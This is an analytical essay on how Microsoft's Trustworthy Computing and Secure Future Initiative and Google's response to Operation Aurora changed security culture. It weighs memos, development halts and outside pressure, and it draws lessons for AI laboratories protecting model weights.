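# Security culture turnarounds at Microsoft and Google, and what AI laboratories can take from them

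## The three episodes and the terms needed to follow them

Security culture is what people in an organisation habitually do when security conflicts with speed, features or convenience. Nearly every software company has a written policy in favour of security, so the culture is visible only in decisions such as whether to delay a product when someone finds a vulnerability a week before release.

Three times in about twenty years, Microsoft or Google set out to change that habit after serious attacks. Microsoft first did so in January 2002, when its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all staff a memo launching a company-wide programme called Trustworthy Computing. Google did so after Operation Aurora, a campaign of intrusions that reached its corporate network in 2009. Microsoft tried again in November 2023 with the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a few months after a group linked to China read senior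 US officials' email on Microsoft's servers.

These episodes are worth studying because they can show which leadership moves, meaning acts by executives, changed what engineers did. A leadership move may be a halt to development work, a pay rule, a public disclosure, or a release gate, which is a required security check that can stop a product from shipping. AI laboratories have a practical interest in the answer because their most valuable asset, the model weights, fits in a set of files. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model, and the company can't cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password.

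### The worms of 2001

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. A patch is an update that repairs the mistake, though only on machines whose owners install it. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone directing it, often through a vulnerability.

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye published details of a vulnerability in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft had a patch available that month, according to MSDN Magazine's *Lessons Learned from Sircam and Code Red* (2001). Code Red, a worm that exploited the vulnerability, appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly at first because every copy started its random number generator from the same value, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Every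 infected machine therefore attacked the same list of random addresses, and mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. On 19 July a nearly identical version appeared that used a different starting value on each machine. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute.

Restarting a computer removed Code Red but left the hole open, and the worm's traffic was so heavy that day that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. On 4 August another worm, Code Red II, began spreading through the same hole. Its code was new, and unlike Code Red it left a back door, a hidden way for anyone to control the machine later.

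Nimda came next. CERT/CC, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, first published *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) on 18 September. The advisory lists several ways the worm spread, including email, shared folders and the pages of infected websites. In a revision a week later, CERT/CC (2001) explained that Nimda also looked for the back doors that Code Red II had left. IT World Canada reported that Nimda relied on flaws that had been public for months and still reached tens of thousands of computers within hours.

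Most of the infected machines belonged to Microsoft's customers, but Microsoft confirmed to IT World Canada that Code Red had also infected two servers of its Hotmail email service, one of them a test system. It said the worm had compromised no user data. The loss of trust hurt Microsoft more than these infections did. In September, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to start looking at rival web servers, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) reported.

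The first turnaround followed a series of attacks mainly on computers outside Microsoft, although Gates's 2002 memo is often described as following a break-in at the company itself. In the full text that The Register printed, Gates pointed to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and to "a number of malicious and highly publicized computer viruses". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* likewise cites a run of outbreaks that included Code Red, Nimda and the "I Love You" email worm. Gates did not mention the October 2000 break-in at Microsoft, which was over more than a year before the memo. Staff had noticed employees' passwords going to an outside email address, and the company said that the intruder had been able to reach the source code of one future product. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker Tapped Into Microsoft for 3 Months* (2000) put the length of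 the break-in at three months, whereas Microsoft, according to CIOL, was confident that high-level access had lasted only from 14 to 25 October.

### The intrusion into Google

In the Google episode the company itself was the victim, and readers need two more terms to follow what happened. Phishing is the use of a deceptive message, such as a fake parcel notice, to get somebody to click a link, open a file or type in a password. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch for it, so even a careful administrator cannot keep them out by installing an update, as was possible with Code Red in 2001.

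The fullest account of the first days comes from the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who interviewed members of Google's security team for her book *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends* (2021), excerpted in Literary Hub. On a Monday afternoon in mid-December 2009, an intern on the team was examining an alarm. Google had just installed new tripwires across its network and false alarms were constant, so it seemed likely that another intern had entered the wrong system by mistake. Then the activity began to move from one employee's computer to another. An engineer in Zurich took over the investigation overnight and concluded that Google was under attack.

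Google called in Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Internal investigators questioned employees around the world about why their machines had opened particular files, and by the end of the day they had ruled out an insider. Mandiant traced the logs back from one infected machine to the next and found that several employees in the Beijing office who used an outside chat service had each clicked on a link in the same short, abusive message. The link led to a website in Taiwan, which ran a zero-day attack on Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser and installed encrypted malicious software. The intruders could then enter and leave Google's network through those few computers. About 250 employees eventually worked on the investigation.

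Perlroth was writing more than a decade later from participants' memories, so the smaller details deserve some caution. The outline fits what Google disclosed at the time. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, wrote in *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010) that an attack originating in China had led to the theft of intellectual property and that the attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google had evidence that one main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw only subject lines and account information such as the creation date.

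Drummond also reported that, separately from the intrusion, outsiders had been routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of other advocates of human rights in China. Google attributed this to phishing or malware on the users' own computers, not to a breach at Google. The day after Drummond's report, Villeneuve (2010) wrote in *Google's New Approach* that the Chinese government's role was unclear. By 2022 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was calling Aurora an attack "attributed to the Chinese government".

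A few clicks in Beijing exposed so much because Google had a perimeter network, with strong defences at the border between the company and the internet but few checks on anyone already inside. Walker (2022) described the security of that time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". The usual alternative is zero trust, a design in which being on the internal network gives no access by itself. Google named its version BeyondCorp.

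### The forged logins of 2023

The third episode turned on a different weak point, the means by which an online service recognises people who have already logged in. Once a user has entered a password, the service issues an authentication token, a piece of data that proves the login, so that the user need not type the password again at every click. The service signs each token with a signing key, which it keeps secret. A music festival does much the same thing. Staff check a visitor's ticket once at the gate and fasten a wristband, and from then on the guards look only at wristbands. The token is the wristband, and the signing key is the machine that makes it. A thief with the machine can make a wristband in anybody's name and never needs a ticket. (A *security* key is an unrelated object with a confusingly similar name: a small hardware device that serves as a second login factor and resists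 phishing.)

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, according to TechTarget. The group used these tokens to open the mailboxes of at least 22 organisations and 500 people, according to CPO Magazine. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government board that reviews major security incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*.

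Microsoft announced SFI on 2 November 2023, five months before the board's report came out on 2 April 2024, the date given by Bajak (2024) in *Microsoft committed a 'cascade of errors' that let state-backed Chinese hackers break*. The published findings therefore cannot have caused the launch, though the expectation of them may have contributed. The Department of Homeland Security had announced the board's review in August 2023, according to its press release, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Online Exchange incident* (2024), so Microsoft launched the initiative while a federal investigation of the company was under way. In *A new world of security* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, referred to that summer's attacks on cloud services, "including at Microsoft". Microsoft widened the initiative in May 2024, a month after the report.

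Foley (2023), in *It's high time for another sweeping Microsoft security initiative*, placed SFI beside two earlier company-wide efforts, Trustworthy Computing and the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) of 2004. The SDL is the sequence of security tasks that Microsoft requires when building software. Its introduction is one of the few events with a fixed date in the long gap between the first two episodes.

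| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2001 | eEye publishes the IIS vulnerability; Microsoft has a patch out the same month |
| 12 July 2001 | Code Red appears; the fast version follows on 19 July |
| 4 August 2001 | Code Red II begins leaving back doors on infected machines |
| 18 September 2001 | CERT/CC issues its first advisory on Nimda |
| 15 January 2002 | Gates sends the Trustworthy Computing memo |
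| 2004 | Microsoft introduces the SDL |
| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects the Aurora intrusion |
| 12 January 2010 | Google discloses it |
| May and June 2023 | Storm-0558 reads Exchange Online mailboxes with forged tokens |
| July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| August 2023 | The Department of Homeland Security announces the CSRB review |
| 2 November 2023 | Microsoft launches SFI |
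| 2 April 2024 | The CSRB report comes out |
| May 2024 | Microsoft widens SFI |
| 2025 and 2026 | AI laboratories have security incidents of their own, and some change their practices |

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Nobody can observe a security culture directly, and few employees would say they don't care about security. Conduct is a better guide, such as how long a company leaves a known hole open or whether it ever ships a product late because of one. Within about a week of Gates's memo, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) offered a guide to judging Microsoft's progress, on the principle that a company has to earn trust. The CSRB reasoned similarly two decades later when it called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The first reason it gave, in the passage on Schneier on Security, was the series of avoidable errors that had let the intruders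 in. This kind of inference can be wrong, because a careful company may be unlucky and a careless one may go for years without meeting a capable attacker.

Even a real change in conduct is hard to trace to one leadership move, and the memo is only one of several possible explanations for any later improvement in Windows security. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reported that the Windows division was already reviewing its security tools and programmes in the autumn of 2001. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer who contributed to the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), recalls that the team building .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, stopped development that autumn to train its engineers and hunt for bugs. He also recalls that the compiler team began thinking about defences the compiler could add to code automatically. These are an insider's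 recollections, published on a company blog for an anniversary, but they have some credibility because they make the memo look less decisive than the legend does. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as the start of the third security initiative in a year. He thought this one had better chances, partly because it came from the top.

Google's case has the same problem. Walker links Aurora to a new openness about attacks, to the BeyondCorp redesign and to Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in Google's and other companies' software. Perlroth adds a hiring drive with signing bonuses of $100,000. Any of these changes could have made the next intrusion harder, and Google never tested them separately.

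Many attackers had also turned from Windows to web applications by the memo's tenth anniversary, according to Ron Gula, head of the security firm Tenable, in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*. A drop in attacks on Windows might then reflect better code, easier targets elsewhere, or both. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who also wrote for Microsoft's anniversary collection, thinks exploitable bugs are definitely harder to find than they were twenty years earlier, "and yet there are more places to look".

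A clean test of whether the chairman's memo changed Microsoft would need an otherwise identical company that faced the same attackers in the same years but received no memo. Without one, the useful evidence is weaker. We can check whether behaviour changed before or after the order that supposedly changed it, whether it changed only in the teams the order covered, and how other companies with similar products and attackers behaved over the same period.

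## What the leaders ordered and what pressed them to act

The leaders' own texts are the easiest evidence to find, and each has an exact date. They show what an executive wanted people to hear that day, which isn't the same as what he was willing to fund. All four main texts also had readers outside the company. Google's post and Brad Smith's SFI announcement were public from the start. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft's About-Face*, quoted Gates's memo two days after Gates sent it, because the trade paper eWeek had obtained a copy. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), addressed *Prioritizing security above all else* to employees, but the company then published it as an official record.

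Each text can be judged by what an engineer could do with it. If a team finds a vulnerability a week before release, it can use a rule for trade-offs to decide whether security or the release date takes priority. Extra people or money let the team fix the problem without abandoning other work, and a deadline keeps the fix from being put off until next year. If a manager overrules the team anyway, the team needs a named owner to appeal to, and the manager needs some reason to fear the appeal.

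### The four texts

In the memo that The Register printed, Gates wrote that when the choice was between adding features and resolving security problems, "we need to choose security". If a feature might compromise privacy, "that problem gets solved first". He said Microsoft was training all its developers in secure coding and would review Windows and its other products "in the coming months", as the Visual Studio .NET team had already done in December. He gave no budget, finishing date or penalty. He credited the group under Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer, with helping to define Trustworthy Computing, but he put nobody in charge of delivering it.

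A sceptic could also read the memo as part of a product launch. Gates said that making .NET a platform for Trustworthy Computing was more important than any other part of Microsoft's work, and the company released the .NET tools to developers on the day the memo went out (Bekker, 2002, *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo*).

Microsoft's firmer commitments became public outside the memo. Bekker relayed a New York Times report that Microsoft would stop new operating-system work for February and send 7,000 programmers to security training. In July, Gates put the year's cost so far at more than $100 million, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002). The Associated Press, as quoted by Schneier on Security, reported that product engineers' raises and bonuses would depend on how secure their products were. Anyone who judges Microsoft's intentions in 2002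 by the memo alone will therefore underrate them.

Some testimony suggests that the memo itself had an effect. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former Microsoft employee recalled that it "empowered us" in standing up for customers' security and privacy. By this account, people with the same job at other companies had to keep arguing over issues that the memo had settled at Microsoft. This is plausible, since a security engineer can quote the chairman to a product manager. But the account is one person's memory after ten years, and that person was on the side the memo favoured.

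Google's post of January 2010 gave its staff no orders, though its engineers may well have received blunt instructions elsewhere that month. David Drummond's one firm commitment in the post was that Google would stop censoring results on Google.cn, its Chinese search site. Google would spend the next few weeks discussing with the Chinese government whether it could legally run an uncensored version, and he accepted that this might mean closing the site and the company's offices in China. He wrote only one sentence about Google's own defences, saying that the company had already used what it had learned to improve its infrastructure. He then advised users to install patches and be careful with links.

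When Microsoft announced SFI in November 2023, Smith divided it into three parts: defences based on AI, better engineering, and international norms. The last part consisted largely of requests to governments, such as to promise not to plant vulnerabilities in power and water suppliers' networks. He named Charlie Bell, Scott Guthrie and Rajesh Jha as the executives for the engineering part. He promised that within a year more customers would have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, switched on by default. He also promised to halve the time Microsoft took to deal with cloud vulnerabilities, but gave no date.

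The three executives' email to engineers, which Microsoft (2023) published the same day, was more technical. In it, they committed the company to keeping signing keys in hardened hardware and replacing them automatically, with no possibility of human access. This bears directly on what Storm-0558 had exploited. But the executives did not tell engineers what to do when security conflicted with a release date. They expected the changes to speed up innovation as well as improve security, so on their account there was little trade-off to settle. They also credited earlier measures with "an embedded security culture across our company", five months before the CSRB called that culture inadequate.

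Six months later Nadella did settle the trade-off. If security conflicted with another priority, the answer was "Do security", even if that meant giving up new features or ending support for old systems. Ending support is arguably the harder promise, because it takes away something customers already use, whereas Gates had asked product teams to give up features that customers didn't have yet. Nadella also tied part of the senior leaders' pay to progress on security, and made security a factor in hiring and rewards.

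He left the details to a companion post, *Security above all else* (Bell, 2024). The chief information security officer would lead oversight, with new deputies working alongside the engineering teams. Senior leaders would review progress every week and the board every quarter. Bell listed 28 actions, none with a completion date. Eighteen of them set a target of 100%, such as phishing-resistant logins for 100% of user accounts.

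The table covers only the four main texts, without the companion documents and press reports.

| | Gates, January 2002 | Google, January 2010 | Smith, November 2023 | Nadella, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for trade-offs | Security before features | None on security; an end to censoring Google.cn | None | Security before any other priority |
| People and money | Training for all developers; no security budget | None | "Every part of the company"; no security budget | The whole organisation; no security budget |
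| Deadline | None; reviews "in the coming months" | None on security | One year for stronger login defaults; none for faster fixes | None |
| Named owner | None for delivery | None | Bell, Guthrie and Jha, for engineering | None by name; the senior leadership team answers for progress |
| Consequence for failure | None | None | None | Part of senior leaders' pay |

None of the four texts gives a budget for the company's own security work. Smith mentioned $3.2 billion, but Microsoft was to spend it on cloud and AI infrastructure in Australia, including a cyber-defence project with the Australian Signals Directorate. Nadella's rule is nearly identical to the one Gates issued 22 years earlier, and he would probably not have needed to repeat it if Microsoft had still been following it. Google's column has the most gaps, yet Walker dates the BeyondCorp redesign from the same attack. A full set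 of written orders is therefore a poor guide to how much a company will change.

### What Google's leaders did during Aurora

Google's leaders are better judged by what they did in the four weeks before the post. Nicole Perlroth gives the detailed account in the excerpt on Literary Hub. The investigators' war room began as a small conference room, spread to a second and a third, and finally took over an empty building. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, began coming there regularly. Eric Grosse and Heather Adkins, who ran security, pulled in engineers from all over the company and told them to recruit any friends with security experience. Google also approached competitors' staff and people at Fort Meade, home of the US National Security Agency, and offered the $100,000 signing bonuses on the spot.

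Other sources support the outline. The Forward's *Slaves We Were* quotes a Wall Street Journal article of March 2010 in which a person familiar with the investigation said that Brin supervised it himself and moved his office into the security team's building. Levy (2011), in *Inside Google's China misfortune*, describes a Google facility full of security engineers and policy lawyers. Google's own documentary series describes the same growth from one room to a building, according to Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022). In the series, the company finally got rid of the intruder by removing every employee from the network and resetting every password. The series dates the discovery to 14 December 2009, a Monday, which matches the weekday in Perlroth's version.

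These accounts aren't fully independent, since they all rely on people at Google, and Adkins appears in at least two. Perlroth is the only source for the figures of 250 staff and $100,000. In *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, Google claims billions of dollars of new investment and thousands of experts after Aurora, but it gives no years or breakdown, so the claim can't confirm her numbers.

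Brin's motive was only partly security. According to Levy, the theft of Google's intellectual property troubled Brin much less than a repressive government using Google to identify its critics. He wanted Google to respond to the attack by ending its censorship of Google.cn. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, was unconvinced, but Larry Page, the other founder, sided with Brin, and the leadership decided the matter on 10 January 2010. Fortune's *What Google in China shows it's never about shareholders* (2010) also describes Brin overruling Schmidt. Levy writes that the intruders obtained activists' contacts and plans, which is far more than the subject lines from two accounts that Google reported. He may have merged the intrusion with the separate phishing of activists.

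When a founder moves his desk next to the investigators, they can easily borrow people from other teams. Staff cancelled holiday trips, and some slept on campus. Most companies would see something similar in an emergency, and Adkins herself attributed it to the emergency: "When the building is on fire, it's hard to keep the firefighters away." The hiring is better evidence of a lasting change, because experts recruited in December were still on the payroll after the emergency ended.

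### Pressure from customers and governments

Perhaps customers and governments left these leaders little choice, and any competent executive in their position would have sent much the same memo.

Microsoft was under clear outside pressure to improve its security in 2001, though it had already begun trying to reform. *Secure Windows Initiative to Tackle Security Vulnerabilities* (Cherry, 2001) reported on that effort in July. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard) describes the group behind it as essentially a central consulting team that offered product groups education, tools and testing. Then came the Nimda worm and Gartner's advice to consider alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. In a bulletin quoted by Redmond Channel Partner, Gartner complained that patches for IIS arrived almost weekly. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reports the advice more harshly,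 saying that firms hit by both Code Red and Nimda should stop using IIS at once. John Pescatore, who wrote the advice, compared the software to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you were prepared to have it fixed a lot.

Microsoft reacted within about two weeks. The Windows division held conference calls with key customers around the world and announced what Cherry called "yet another security program". Microsoft (2001) described this Strategic Technology Protection Program in its press release of 3 October as an unprecedented mobilisation of people and resources. Account managers would contact large customers, and all customers would get free security support, according to an interview with the head of the Windows division (Microsoft, 2001). One customer quoted in eWeek's *Aiming at Security* called the program "too little, too late" and said it contained nothing new. Microsoft officials more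 or less agreed, but said it was only a beginning.

By January 2002, the criticism was coming from customers, analysts and even national politicians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Urges Top Priority for Product Security* (2002). In Microsoft's anniversary collection, Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS, and that during 2001 he "could feel a change in the company". Gates gave a commercial reason for acting. He wrote that without trustworthy products, people would not be willing or able to use the rest of Microsoft's work.

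Outside pressure explains the timing of the January memo well but its content less well, because the same complaints had produced a rather different programme in October. The October programme mostly helped customers protect the software they already had. The memo was about how Microsoft wrote software, and Cherry considered it the first of the initiatives to cover every product group. It also abandoned an old defence. Microsoft had long maintained that very tight security made software harder to use, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*. Customers had been buying the software on those terms for years, so somebody inside Microsoft had to decide that the terms were wrong.

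One often-cited source of pressure on Microsoft may have come too late to prompt the memo. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reported that John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, had warned senior Microsoft executives that they could lose the Air Force as a customer. The story appeared in March 2002, nearly two months after the memo. Gilligan had held the post since November, so he could have given the warning before January, but the article's date doesn't establish that he did. The threat may have done more to sustain Microsoft's commitment to security than to prompt it. Microsoft's leaders certainly paid attention to large customers. *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* (Schneier) quotes Gilligan recalling that Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, was personally involved in a later project to supply the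 Air Force with a locked-down version of Windows.

Smaller customers could only wait and see. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2002) quotes a network administrator at Bank of America, who said of the initiative that he had "heard that before", about Windows NT, then Windows 2000, then Windows XP.

The pressure on Google came from a long quarrel with Beijing. According to The Forward, the company had agreed to filter its Chinese results in 2006, and Brin complained that blocking had increased after the 2008 Olympics. A press report reproduced in Citizen Lab's *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* called the attacks the apparent final straw, and Brin described them the same way in an interview summarised in Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*. The quarrel explains nearly everything in the January post but not the rebuilding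 of the network, since ending the filtering of search results would not have kept intruders out of Google's computers.

Google had business customers to reassure. The Register's *Google chief 'paranoid' on security after China attack* (2010) reports that Schmidt told 400 chief information officers at a cloud conference that Google was now paranoid about attacks and had disclosed this one to warn others. In January, Drummond had put more weight on the global debate about free speech. By 2022, Walker was presenting the disclosure as a lesson in transparency about attacks. All three reasons may be true, but each suited its audience, so executives' later explanations of why they acted deserve only modest weight.

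SFI allows something close to a before-and-after comparison, because the company, the chief executive and the initiative were the same in November 2023 and May 2024. In November the executives said they had listened to "customers, governments, and partners", according to Microsoft, and announced neither a trade-off rule nor a pay rule. The CSRB published its report in April. In May Microsoft announced both rules, along with quarterly reviews by its own board. Nadella cited the CSRB's findings near the top of his memo, and Bell claimed that the new goals matched all four of the CSRB's recommendations to Microsoft and all twelve to cloud providers. TechTarget interpreted the expansion as a response to the criticism.

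This is the best evidence from the three episodes that outside pressure changed what leaders ordered. It doesn't isolate the effect of that pressure, because both men also cited an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed group, which Microsoft had reported in January 2024. Uren (2024) expected the next push to come from the market, as companies competed to be the most secure.

### Schneier's tests

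Bruce Schneier, a security expert and vocal critic of Microsoft, at first responded warmly to the memo. He told Fisher that he found it hard to take Microsoft's announcements seriously, but that this one came from Gates himself and would be "a sea change" if Gates could carry it out. A week later, in the guide on Schneier on Security, he listed, under seven headings, changes that outsiders could check without arguing about Microsoft's motives.

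| Heading | An example of what he wanted to see |
|---|---|
| Separating data from commands | Email programs that don't run scripts contained in messages |
| Default configurations | A minimal installation, with unneeded features absent and not merely switched off |
| Separating protocols from products | File sharing and printer sharing that users can install one at a time |
| Building secure software | Server programs that run without an administrator's powers |
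| Transparency and auditability | Strong audit records in every product |
| Advance publication | New protocols published at least a year before products use them |
| Engaging the community | An independent body to assess vulnerabilities that outsiders find |

The method works best on the second test, because anyone can install Windows and see what is running, without access to Microsoft's offices or an opinion about Gates's sincerity. The result matters because Code Red attacked copies of IIS on machines that nobody was using as web servers.

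Some of the other tests measured agreement with Schneier more than they measured security. He wanted Microsoft to drop its plans for automatic updates over the internet until it could deliver them securely and reliably, while Gates wanted customers to get fixes automatically. The worms of 2001 had spread through holes that already had patches, so Microsoft might have failed the test by pressing ahead with imperfect automatic updates and still protected more people.

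Schneier preferred measures that outsiders can see, with one exception. He called tying pay to security "the best way to effect a cultural change inside Microsoft". Nadella's 2024 pay rule follows that advice, at least for the senior leaders. Bell's list does less well by Schneier's standard of independent measurement, because only Microsoft can check even an exact promise, such as protecting 100% of user accounts.

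## How Microsoft changed the way Windows was built

The best record of what the orders meant for an engineer's working day comes from the people who ran Microsoft's security work in 2002. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard wrote much of it. Lipner took charge in 2001 of the Secure Windows Initiative, the small consulting team that predated the worms, and Howard was one of its engineers. Their first article was *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003), and they went over the same ground twenty years later in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (Lipner and Howard, 2023). Both men had helped to build the programme they described, and Lipner counts the SDL as his greatest achievement. Their accounts are good evidence of what engineers did, but weaker evidence of whether customers ended up safer, and weaker still of what the product teams had to give up.

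According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, the initiative began with two or three people who were supposed to read all the code in Windows, find the security bugs and report them for others to fix. Lipner later called this approach "completely naive". The group soon switched to training and advising the product teams. Howard recalls in Microsoft's anniversary collection that this worked well but could not scale, because the teams kept asking the same questions. He and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers into the book *Writing Secure Code*. Howard gave Gates a copy in December 2001, and it became the textbook for what followed.

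### Two months without new features

The best-known act of the Trustworthy Computing programme was a halt to work on Windows, which Microsoft seems to have planned before Gates sent his memo. Lipner told Stevenson in September 2002, in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, that the .NET team's security stoppage of late 2001 had prompted his group to ask what the equivalent would be for Windows. The group drew up a plan and schedule in December and got approval from "pretty senior levels". TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) puts the decision after the memo, at an off-site meeting. Lipner's version deserves more weight, because he was there and was speaking within the year. But he was less sure about the approval years later, when he told Infosecurity Magazine that, as he remembered it, nobody had ever said yes or no before work on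 Windows suddenly stopped.

The idea had sounded absurd to some at first. Glenn Pittaway, a security manager at Microsoft, recalled in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* that .NET had a few hundred developers, whereas Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker". Lipner put the .NET team at between one and two thousand people, so the difference in size may have been smaller than Pittaway remembers.

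In the last week of January, about four people trained everyone who contributed to Windows. They used a conference room that held about 950 people and filled it ten times. Program managers (who write the specifications for features), developers and testers had separate courses. Neowin, quoting a history published by Microsoft, describes two sessions a day for five days, also ten in total.

Then, on 1 February, feature work stopped. The sources describe the next two months as overlapping tasks, not week by week. Teams began with threat models, structured lists of what an attacker might try against each part of the product, and used them to decide which code to examine first. Developers then reviewed code while testers attacked the product, and designers looked for features that Windows could switch off or run with fewer privileges. Lipner's group had built a database so that an individual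 developer would sign off on each file in Windows. Sample code that Microsoft supplied to outside programmers had top priority. It did not run as part of Windows, but customers copied it into their own applications, so one unsafe example could put the same flaw in many programs.

By the end of March the teams had made a set of design changes and begun to fix the vulnerabilities they had found. The remaining fixes went through the ordinary development cycle.

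The sources differ somewhat on the size and length of the halt. ACSAC's *Distinguished Practitioner*, a conference biography of Lipner, puts the number of participants at over 8,000. Lipner told Stevenson that his colleagues trained 8,500 people, out of a team of close to 9,000, and TechSpective gives a figure of nearly 10,000 developers. Lipner's 8,500 is probably the best figure, since he gave it the same year.

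Accounts differ on how long the halt lasted. Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported on 11 February that Microsoft had suspended development for one month. Howard and Lipner put it at two months. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, wrote that Microsoft had stopped work on three Windows releases for 10 to 12 weeks, though he may have counted some of the repair work after March. Either way, the halt lasted about twice as long as Microsoft had announced, and management's willingness to let it continue is better evidence of commitment than the original promise.

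No source gives a cost for the halt alone. According to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003), Steve Ballmer spoke of a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing when he launched Windows Server 2003 in April 2003. That was about twice the figure Gates had given the previous July, and both sums cover more than the two-month halt. The halt itself took roughly 1,400 years of labour, since 8,500 people worked for two months. Assuming each year of labour cost Microsoft $100,000, that comes to about $140 million in staff time. Any sales lost to a later release would be extra. In September 2002 Lipner still expected Windows Server 2003 to come out that year, but it was not released until the following April.

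Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the work was chaotic, which people don't talk about, and that his team was only "one step ahead of the developers". He called the threat-modelling methods of the time "immature and pretty awful". He thought one of the biggest mistakes was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, who attack a product to find its vulnerabilities, because most developers would never be good at it. These admissions are more believable than praise from Lipner would be, since he had no obvious reason to invent them.

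The memo probably mattered most outside Windows. Between March and the summer of 2002, the teams behind Visual Studio .NET, SQL Server, Exchange, Commerce Server and Office each stopped for one to two months. Lipner said that work on security in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the Trustworthy Computing programme. Howard wrote more bluntly, in an article for Microsoft about Windows Vista, that big changes in a large software company happen only when the boss orders them. Both statements are broadly consistent with the December plan, since a few specialists could persuade one division to stop, particularly after Code Red and Nimda, but had no means of making Office do the same.

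### A flaw that Windows Server 2003 escaped

A good test of the work came in March 2003, a month before Windows Server 2003 went on sale. Microsoft (2003) issued security bulletin MS03-007 about a vulnerability that attackers were already using against web servers running Windows 2000.

The mistake was a buffer overrun. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for incoming text, then copies the text in without checking that it fits. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run it as instructions.

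In this case the unchecked buffer was in ntdll.dll, a core component of Windows. Attackers reached it through WebDAV, an extension to the web's basic protocol that lets people edit files on a remote server. The attacker sent a specially formed WebDAV request, which the IIS web server passed on. The buffer then overflowed, and the attacker's code ran with the operating system's own privileges.

Windows 2000 made this easy. Its server editions installed and ran IIS by default, with WebDAV switched on. Many administrators had turned WebDAV off, but Netcraft's *Three Quarters of Microsoft-IIS Sites Have WebDAV Enabled* found it still on at around three quarters of the servers running this version of IIS. Netcraft estimated that this left more than 6 million websites vulnerable when Microsoft announced the flaw.

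Microsoft tested Windows Server 2003 as well and found it unaffected. Even if the faulty code had still been there, the attack would have met several other obstacles.

| What the attack needed | Windows 2000 Server | Windows Server 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The unchecked buffer | Present | Absent |
| A running web server | IIS on by default | IIS off by default in most editions |
| WebDAV | On by default | Off by default |
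| A request long enough to overflow the buffer | Accepted by default | Blocked by a default limit of 16 kilobytes |
| An overflow that goes unnoticed | No check in the program | A check that stops the program |
| Useful powers afterwards | Full control of the machine | A restricted account |

The check in the fifth row came from the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. Lipner told Stevenson that after the push, Microsoft rebuilt the whole server system with a compiler option called /GS. It puts a marker value in memory next to a buffer and checks it before the program continues. The option doesn't fix the programmer's mistake, but if an overrun has changed the marker, the program stops with an error and the attacker's code usually doesn't run.

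Several of these defaults matched the emergency advice given to Windows 2000 administrators that month. CERT/CC told them to disable IIS if they could, otherwise to disable WebDAV, and failing that to limit the size of requests. Windows Server 2003 customers would have had those protections without reading any advice. Anyone who needed WebDAV could still turn it on, as ServerWatch's *IIS 6.0 on Windows Server 2003* describes.

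The measures in the table aren't equally valuable, because only the first removes the flaw. Turning off IIS or WebDAV closes one route to it, and Netcraft warned at the time that attackers might find routes through other components or products. The last two measures can also limit the damage from overruns that nobody has discovered yet.

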